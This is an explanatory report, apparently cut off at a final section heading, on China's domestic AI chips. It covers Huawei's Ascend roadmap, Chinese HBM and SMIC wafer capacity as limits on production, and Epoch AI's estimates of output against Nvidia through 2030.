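# China's domestic AI chips: supply, buyers, and the effect on model development and governance

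## What are China's AI accelerators, and who designs them?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the accelerators that most of the world's AI developers use. The US government restricts exports of Nvidia's best accelerators to China, and Chinese companies now design a range of alternatives. Huawei's Ascend line is the largest. The best known of the other designers are Cambricon, Kunlunxin and T-Head.

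Chinese firms design these chips, but foreign firms sometimes manufacture them. Like Nvidia, the designers depend on foundries, which manufacture chips for other firms, and on separate memory makers. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Huawei's newer chips rely much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

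### The parts of an accelerator

A finished accelerator is a package of several dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from larger wafers. The logic dies do the arithmetic. The memory beside them stores the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and feeds them to the logic. Leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Thousands of very fine wires connect each stack to the logic through a slab of silicon underneath. A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more arithmetic in a package put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) explains that Huawei's 910C similarly combines two of its earlier 910B chips.

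The remaining part is the link to other chips. A leading model is too large for one accelerator, so many accelerators must share the work and exchange results. Makers therefore sell groups of chips joined by especially fast links. Nvidia's standard group has 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, and its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, takes up to 8,192 chips from the 950 series. Huawei calls such a group a SuperPoD or supernode, and calls the protocol that links the chips UnifiedBus. The purpose is to make thousands of processors work as one computer, according to *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a Huawei press text reproduced by LiveNews.co.nz.

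Chipmakers rate a chip by its peak speed, which is the number of arithmetic operations it would perform each second if all its arithmetic units were constantly busy. The usual unit is the petaflop (PFLOPS), a thousand trillion operations per second. The rating depends on how many bits represent each number, which is 16 in the FP16 format, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Halving the bits makes the numbers less precise but typically makes a chip designed for the shorter format about twice as fast. The lost precision harms training more than inference.

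### What the chips are used for

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the larger stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. This takes thousands of accelerators working on one job for weeks or months and constantly exchanging data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers do much of this by having the model produce answers, grading them, and adjusting its parameters accordingly. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference.

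Inference has two phases, which strain different parts of the chip. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory in many multiplications at once, and the speed of the logic dies limits how fast it runs. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it has to read the relevant parameters again, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to logic, usually limits the speed of this phase.

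Suppose a chip has to read 40 gigabytes of a model's parameters to generate each token. With a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, it can read them 40 times a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second. With 4 terabytes per second, the limit is 100. Faster logic would not raise either limit. When the chip serves many users together, each reading of the parameters serves all of them, but the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately.

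Huawei divides its current generation by workload. The Ascend 950PR is for prefill, and the 950DT is for decode and training. The two chips use the same logic dies but different memory.

### The designers

Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company based in Shenzhen, has the broadest business of the four. It designs its Ascend chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, sells them both as parts and in complete systems, and lets partner firms build their own hardware around them. Customers can also rent computing power; AAP's *Huawei Cloud*, a company announcement, advertises computing on CloudMatrix 384 systems. Ascend chips are harder to program than Nvidia's, so Huawei has reason to support outside developers. In September 2025 it promised to open the source code of CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming software, with the core components to follow that December. It also pledged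 1,500 petaflops of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year to outside developers.

Cambricon is an independent chip designer that researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2016. Its shares have traded in Shanghai since 2020. It has no large cloud service or model business of its own, so it depends on orders from other companies. It lost money for years, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) treats its turn to profit as historic.

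Kunlunxin and T-Head both come from large internet companies. Kunlunxin began as the chip unit of Baidu, the search company, and became a separate firm in 2021. T-Head is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. T-Head's chips are called Zhenwu. Each parent is a ready first customer, and its engineers can adapt their models to the chips before anyone else has to. Both firms also sell to other customers. Hygon, Moore Threads and Biren design accelerators too.

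### The chips compared

The table compares the main Chinese chips with three of Nvidia's. The peak figures are "dense" rates. Nvidia's data sheets also list a higher rate that applies only when many of the numbers are zero, and comparing one kind of rate with the other is very misleading. A question mark means there is no confirmed figure from the maker.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Date |
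|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 (FP16) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Q1 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Q4 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960, as planned in 2025 | 2 (FP8), 4 (FP4) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 960DT Q1 2027, 960PR Q3 2027 |
| Cambricon Siyuan line | ? | ? | ? | on sale |
| Kunlunxin P800 | ? | ? | ? | in use by 2025 |
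| Kunlunxin M100 and M300 | ? | ? | ? | announced for 2026 and 2027 |
| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | ? | ? | ? | in use by 2026 |
| T-Head Zhenwu V900 | about three times the M890 | ? | ? | Q1 2027 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 (FP8) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 (FP8) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 (FP8), 13.5 (FP4) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2025 |

*Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (Zhang and Jia, 2025) reports 300 petaflops for a 384-chip system, and dividing that by 384 gives the figure for the 910C. The row for the 960 follows the plan that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu (2025), presented in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

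Missing information makes it hard to rank the Chinese firms against one another. T-Head describes the V900 as the most powerful Chinese AI chip, but the only supporting evidence in a report from the state-run Global Times, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026), is the chip's ratio to the M890, which is not enough to establish the claim. Even if the V900 beats Huawei's 950, its lead might be very short, because Huawei's next chip goes on sale in the same quarter as the V900.

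Huawei's 950 has less silicon than the 910C it replaces, with two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and this reduces yield more at SMIC than it did at TSMC. Some of the 950's silicon is used to make the chip more programmable. It supports in hardware the style of execution that Nvidia's CUDA relies on. Earlier Ascend chips did not, which made it hard to move software to them from Nvidia's chips.

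Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which Chinese firms can make in quantity. Huawei announced the 950 generation in 2025 with what TrendForce called self-developed HBM, but the 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C, and a purported photograph shows its memory modules too far from the logic for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, the scarcity of HBM explains the split between the 950PR and the 950DT as much as engineering does. Huawei puts the plentiful memory in the 950PR, the chip for prefill, where slower memory matters least, and the scarce HBM in the 950DT. Even the 950DT comes in a smaller version with 96 gigabytes of memory.

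Huawei's 950PR probably has roughly the same interconnect speed as Nvidia's Blackwell. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists 2 terabytes per second for the 950PR, but that figure most likely counts traffic in both directions, while the 0.9 often given for Blackwell counts only one. The 950PR's one-way speed would then be about 1 terabyte per second, up from 0.4 on the 910C.

### Huawei's change of plan

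In September 2025 Huawei planned to release one generation a year after the 950, with the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028. The 960 will also come in two versions, both now due earlier than planned. On 17 September 2026 rotating chairman David Wang announced that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, identifies the 960DT as the version for training. Its launch is nine months earlier than first planned, according to Cooter (2026) in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, and the 960PR's is one quarter earlier.

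Huawei has also changed the release order. In the 950 generation, the version with slower memory came first and the 950DT followed three quarters later. This time the DT comes first, only about a quarter after its predecessor's planned launch. Huawei may expect more HBM in 2027 than it had in early 2026, or customers may need a chip for training and decode more urgently than one for prefill. The launch date doesn't establish either explanation, and it gives little indication of how many chips will follow. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports more than 1,000 supernodes in place in September 2026, and they run on the 910C.

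Epoch AI, writing before the change, expected Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It put the gap in peak FP4 arithmetic at almost 7 times today and roughly 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure is consistent with the 950 still being Huawei's best chip that year. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that each new generation is meant to double the computing power of the last. With the 960DT on sale from the first quarter, the 2027 gap would therefore be nearer 9 times, which is still wider than today's.

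The 960PR may matter more, judging by its specifications. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the chip's FP4 performance is double what observers had expected. If they expected the 4 petaflops in the 2025 plan, the chip would reach about 8, which the old schedule implied for the 970 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI had identified the 970 as the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a late-2024 chip, so the lag in FP4 performance would shrink from four years to a little under three. However, FP4 is mainly a format for inference, so the gain may not carry over to training.

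Later steps look harder because SMIC's next manufacturing process should fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. Most of the fourfold gain Huawei planned between the 950 and the 970 therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which raise the risk of defects. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic vertically, using a technique called LogicFolding. Huawei is starting with smartphone chips, and the first Ascend to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

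### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Most researchers add up different chips using H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic rate. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 rate by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C does not handle FP8 natively, so Epoch AI compares FP16 rates instead, about 780 trillion against 989 trillion. The 910C therefore counts as 0.79 of an H100, a higher value than the newer 950DT's.

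US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The 950DT's TPP is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000, and the H100's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length is meant to stop a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because its numbers are half as long. This works for the 950, which performs 2,000 trillion operations per second at four bits and so also scores 8,000. It works less well for Nvidia's B300, whose four-bit (FP4) rate is three times its eight-bit (FP8) rate. The B300's lead over the 950DT therefore depends on the format, with 4.5 times as many operations per second in FP8 and 6.75 times as many in FP4.

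Both units measure only arithmetic performance. The 950PR and 950DT therefore get identical scores, although the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth and would generate answers far faster. The H100 and H200 also score the same as each other in both units. A 950DT equals about 1.2 H100s in memory bandwidth, more than double its arithmetic score.

Assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI finds that the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent. If the $20,000 figure predates that increase, the B300 also offers more bandwidth per dollar.

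Peak figures also assume that the chip is always busy. In practice, its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that a workload uses, called utilisation, depends heavily on software. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis ran the same Nvidia system with two programs for serving models and got 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one and 9,228 with the other. This nearly fivefold difference, from software alone, is about as large as the hardware gap between a 950DT and a B300. CANN is younger than CUDA and far fewer people work with it; Wang put the number of monthly active developers in Huawei's AI chip ecosystem at 5,270. Epoch AI therefore expects Ascend chips to deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalent figures, though it gives no measured figure for the shortfall.

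## How many can China make, and what limits the number?

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and it would make more if it could get enough high-bandwidth memory. That is Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing production. If that share is right, Chinese designers together will add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year, under 5 per cent of what Nvidia adds.

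Huawei releases few figures. When David Wang announced the supernode total in September, he did not break down shipments, according to AsiaOne. Outside researchers therefore estimate output from the supply of parts, and their results depend on how many dies, memory stacks and packages are usable after each step of production.

### From wafer to finished chip

Production runs in two streams, logic and memory, which meet near the end when a packaging firm joins them.

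In the logic stream, lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto the wafer, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which use a longer wavelength and can't print such fine lines in one exposure. SMIC splits a dense layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another. This works, but each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misaligning the patterns.

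TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, and confirmed that SMIC had made it on N+3, a denser descendant of SMIC's 7-nanometre process (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 950 and 960 to use N+3 as well. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors.

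The memory stream starts with wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker etches vertical holes through each wafer and fills them with copper so that signals can pass between layers. It glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, and cuts it into dies. It then stacks eight or twelve dies, with tiny solder bumps between them.

The packaging firm then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks together and tests the result. A failure at this stage is expensive because it wastes parts that already worked. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of packages for Huawei's earlier chips succeeded. Even so, packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry, because foreign chipmakers have sent assembly work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. The finished package goes onto a circuit board with its power supply and network links, and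 the board goes into a server.

Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from wafer start to finished chip. A wafer started in August would yield finished chips in January, so new capacity that opens in the second half of a year adds almost nothing to that year's output.

### Yield and the size of a die

One speck of dust or one flaw in a printed layer can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the share of dies that have none:

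Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. D × A is the average number of defects on a die, and the exponential gives the probability that a die has none.

At an illustrative density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 400 mm² die, the size in Huawei's 950, averages 0.8 defects, and exp(−0.8) gives a yield of about 45 per cent. At the same density, a 665 mm² die, the size in the 910C, averages 1.33 defects, for a yield of about 26 per cent.

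Larger dies produce fewer working chips because fewer fit on a wafer and a larger share of them have defects. A standard 12-inch wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 mm² or 80 dies of 665 mm². After defects, about 63 of the smaller dies work, or 21 of the larger ones. Huawei's 950 uses two of the smaller dies and its 910C uses two of the larger, so one wafer yields about 31 950s or ten 910Cs. A 950 is equivalent to only 0.51 of an H100, compared with 0.79 for the 910C, but a wafer of 950s still provides nearly twice as much total computing power, which gives Huawei a strong reason to accept the weaker chip.

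The true defect density may be higher. Epoch AI gives a similar example using the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip. If 70 per cent of those dies work, the formula implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and an 800 mm² die on the same process would yield 12 per cent. At that density the 950's dies would yield about 35 per cent and the 910C's about 18 per cent, so the advantage of small dies grows as defect density rises. The formula understates how many dies can be sold because it counts every defect as fatal, while makers can often switch off a faulty block and sell the die with slightly less computing power.

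### Chinese memory

CXMT, or ChangXin Memory Technologies, is China's largest DRAM maker and the main domestic source of HBM. It took 10 per cent of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). But only a small part of its capacity makes HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates used by Epoch AI put CXMT's HBM wafer starts at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, or about 9 per cent of its DRAM wafers. They rise to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, adds perhaps a tenth of CXMT's output.

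CXMT is now moving to HBM3E, the generation that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported at the end of August that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of the output was usable, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, but that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

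Stacking can produce a yield gap like this because losses compound across layers. If all the losses came from stacking eight dies, with the same chance of failure at every layer, a 70 per cent yield would require each layer to succeed about 96 per cent of the time. At 84 per cent per layer, the yield of the whole stack would fall to 25 per cent. Modest improvements at each layer would therefore raise output a great deal, and CXMT has already sent customers a revised design meant to achieve that.

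CXMT's customers are so short of memory that it is worthwhile for the company to start production even though it has to scrap or rework three stacks in four. HBM from unofficial channels can cost these customers several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs hampered their efforts to expand production. CXMT's HBM3E won't relieve the shortage in 2026, because stacks finished in December will go into chips that Huawei and others sell in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as the possible date for mass production.

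Huawei has been trying to secure its own supply of memory. It said in 2025 that all its planned Ascend chips would carry HBM of its own design, according to Fortune (2025), but it needs a factory to make that memory. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, describes a plan to build a state-backed DRAM plant in Shenzhen with the memory maker SwaySure. ChinaTechNews.com's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) places the project within an alleged network of 11 plants that Huawei runs behind state-owned fronts. Huawei denies that the network exists. Even if the reports are accurate, a plant at this stage would not supply memory until later in the decade.

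### Stockpiled foreign dies and memory

Chinese manufacturing alone could not have produced the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Each 910C uses two dies, so this supply was enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs.

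Chinese firms also bought foreign HBM in bulk before the US restrictions took effect. The US government announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, and 11.4 million in all. With other suppliers, the total was about 13 million. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million 910Cs.

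Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026. It assumes Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. From late 2024 through 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. Because one package in five failed, making those chips used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

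Epoch AI then adds an estimate of smuggled memory, for which the evidence is much weaker. It takes the published monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly supply restricted HBM to China, counts everything above their normal revenue as smuggling, and converts that amount to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. The result implies that some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, leaving enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 in 2026. Epoch AI calls this speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario. The distributors' revenue had returned to normal by September 2025, so Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the alleged scheme, believed it had stopped, though they thought other channels might exist.

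### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Each version of the Ascend can use only certain kinds of memory, so Epoch AI estimates each source of memory separately and then adds up the chips. For example, the old Samsung stacks are too slow and too small for the 950DT but work in the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | non-HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
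| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

The last column is the number of units multiplied by the ratings of 0.51 and 0.79. By the same method, the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will make are equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and together they provide about one twenty-sixth as much computing power as Nvidia's.

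About 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power for the year comes from chips that use foreign HBM. Another 43 per cent comes from the 950PR, its chip for prefill. The remaining 14 per cent comes from chips with Chinese HBM, the only ones that Huawei can both keep making and use for every purpose.

Huawei's output is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in Epoch AI's median case, and only 6 per cent even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. The total for Huawei matches a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is limited support for the total, because the largest line in the table, the 750,000 950PRs, is also a reported Huawei plan, and both totals would be too high if Huawei fell short of its plans.

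The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. If CXMT started 30,000 HBM wafers a month throughout 2026, it would process 360,000 in the year. But the estimate assumes that CXMT reaches that rate only in December and that wafers take five months to become chips. These two assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Both are sensible, but the estimate would be considerably higher if CXMT reached full speed a few months earlier.

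The estimate also predates Huawei's decision to bring the 960DT forward to early 2027. The memory for the first units now has to come from wafers that entered production in 2026, so Huawei may hold back HBM that Epoch AI assigned to the 950DT. Under the 2025 plan, a 960 carries 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as three of the smaller 950DTs, but has the computing power of only two. An earlier launch gives customers a better chip sooner, but it may reduce the total computing power Huawei ships as long as memory limits production. Peddie notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up with demand.

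### The fall that SemiAnalysis forecast

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They put 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs, and thought foreign HBM would run out by the end of the year. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM.

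Patel and colleagues were close on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure a year later is 240,000 chips, though each needs less memory than a 910C. Their overall forecast was too low mainly because of Huawei's 950PR. They had considered slower kinds of memory and dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving models at scale. Huawei designed the 950PR around such memory anyway, and it accounts for 750,000 of the roughly 1.2 million chips between the forecast and the later estimate. The rest use foreign HBM, which lasted longer than they expected. Smuggling may have added to that supply, and their forecast of a fall explicitly assumed there would be none.

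They were right if the 950PR is excluded. Epoch AI estimates 750,000 other chips with HBM for 2026, slightly fewer than its estimate of 800,000 for 2025. With the 950PR included, the number of chips nearly doubles between the two years, but Huawei's total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, rises by only about half if a 910B counts as half a 910C.

### SMIC's wafers and the other designers

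Patel and colleagues argued that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had replaced logic dies as the limit on production. They expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but many of the dies would have no HBM to go with them. They also pointed out that in trade talks with the US, China asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

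Their argument depends on how many advanced wafers SMIC can make, and published figures differ more than twofold. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which put the whole country's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month. Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

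A rough calculation suggests that Huawei alone could need nearly 18,000 wafers a month from SMIC. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and with one package in five failing, all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 3,500. The 910Cs need another 4,300 if SMIC makes all their dies, with none from the TSMC stock. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, and 40 million phone processors would take about 10,000 wafers a month, more than the entire Ascend line. If SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month, Huawei can get all the logic dies it wants, and only memory limits its AI chip output. If SMIC can make fewer than 20,000, Huawei's phones and AI chips would take almost all of them.

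Competition for those wafers is growing. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call the shortage of wafers a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips, but they don't rank it against memory. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported for the state-run Global Times that SMIC's revenue reached another record of $3.19 billion in the third quarter and that the company shifted capacity towards Chinese customers.

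These results are weaker evidence about AI accelerators than they seem. SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter was 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to AnySilicon, or about 490,000 12-inch wafers. Even the higher estimate of its advanced capacity is only an eighth of that, so the company could be busy overall for reasons largely unrelated to accelerators. The AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun singled out in November were supporting parts: controllers, specialty memory, and chips made on a process typically used for power supply.

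Of Huawei's competitors, Cambricon has the most ambitious reported plan, with a target of 500,000 accelerators in 2026, though analysts expect fewer. If each chip needed as much logic silicon as Huawei's 910C, meeting that target would take about 5,000 wafers a month. SMIC could supply that many only if its capacity is well above Nikkei's figure.

Memory is a harder obstacle for Cambricon. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's. The remaining quarter of CXMT's HBM would equip about 70,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, shared among Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and all the other designers. These designers' fifth of the foreign stockpile could have equipped about 430,000 more, but they have been drawing on it since 2024. To come near its target, Cambricon would need a lot of smuggled HBM, or would have to use much less or much slower memory in each chip,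 so the analysts' lower numbers are more plausible. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall to 70 per cent in 2027 and 65 per cent in 2028 as its rivals expand.

Huawei could ease the competition for logic by making its own. According to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Once fully equipped, the three plants could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. SMIC also planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates these plants. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and they expect its plants to free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon and others.

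However, a company that has bought chipmaking machines may still be far from producing good dies. In August 2026 James still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry. That description may leave out plants that serve one customer, but nothing in it suggests that Huawei's plants have changed the market. In 2026, memory seems to limit Huawei more than the supply of dies does, while smaller designers may well be short of both.

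### Why the limit shifts by 2028

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia depends on how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch AI calculates both for a scenario in which Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, excluding stockpiles, smuggling and 950PR chips.

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, because its suppliers start far more HBM wafers and waste fewer of them. Its chips also have 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so their total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 CXMT and XMC should have expanded and improved their yields, which reduces Nvidia's HBM advantage to 11 times. But its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the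 confidence intervals, the gap exceeds 20 times.

Memory is therefore most of the problem now and about half of it in 2028. By then, extra HBM will help Huawei less than it helps Nvidia, because Huawei's processors will be much weaker. Huawei could make more chips by putting less memory on each, but it would then need more logic dies, and the shortage could shift from CXMT's memory to SMIC's dies.

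The 9 is less certain than the 11 because it depends on the specifications of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which aren't final. Epoch AI expects this chip to make up most of Nvidia's output in 2028 and assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory and 38 petaflops in FP4. Earlier reports gave it a terabyte, but Nvidia is considering less because HBM is scarce and expensive for it too. A Rubin Ultra with 256 gigabytes would have about 11 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as a 960 with the specifications planned in 2025, while one with a terabyte would have less than 3 times as much. Part of the shift from memory to chip performance therefore depends on a forecast of how Nvidia will respond to the memory shortage.

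Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth. Its chips that use Chinese HBM would supply 1.4 per cent as much total bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028.

Smuggling HBM would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

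### A scenario for 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and it could devote more than 30 per cent of that capacity to HBM. Together, these changes would raise its HBM capacity about tenfold from its level at the end of 2026. SwaySure and other Chinese makers should also be producing HBM by 2030. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year.

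Epoch AI goes further and assumes 2 million, with 30 per cent for HBM. That 30 per cent would be 18 times the HBM capacity of late 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, the generation after the 970, with 384 gigabytes of memory and 16 petaflops in FP4. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The 980 has no published specifications, and Epoch AI presents this as one scenario, much rougher than its estimates for 2026 to 2028.

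The scenario assumes there will be enough logic dies. Its 980 has eight times the arithmetic performance of a 950, but SMIC's next process should be only about 20 per cent denser. If the rest of the gain came from extra silicon, each chip would need the equivalent of 13 of today's 400 mm² dies. At the 45 per cent yield in the earlier example, Huawei would need roughly 50,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, about equal to the higher estimates of SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026 and 2027. Better yields or a more efficient design would reduce that number. TrendForce, again citing Nikkei, reports that China also aims to add another 500,000 advanced wafers of capacity by 2030. If that expansion falls far short, Huawei could run short of SMIC's wafers before it runs short of CXMT's memory.

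## Who sells the chips in China, and who gets them?

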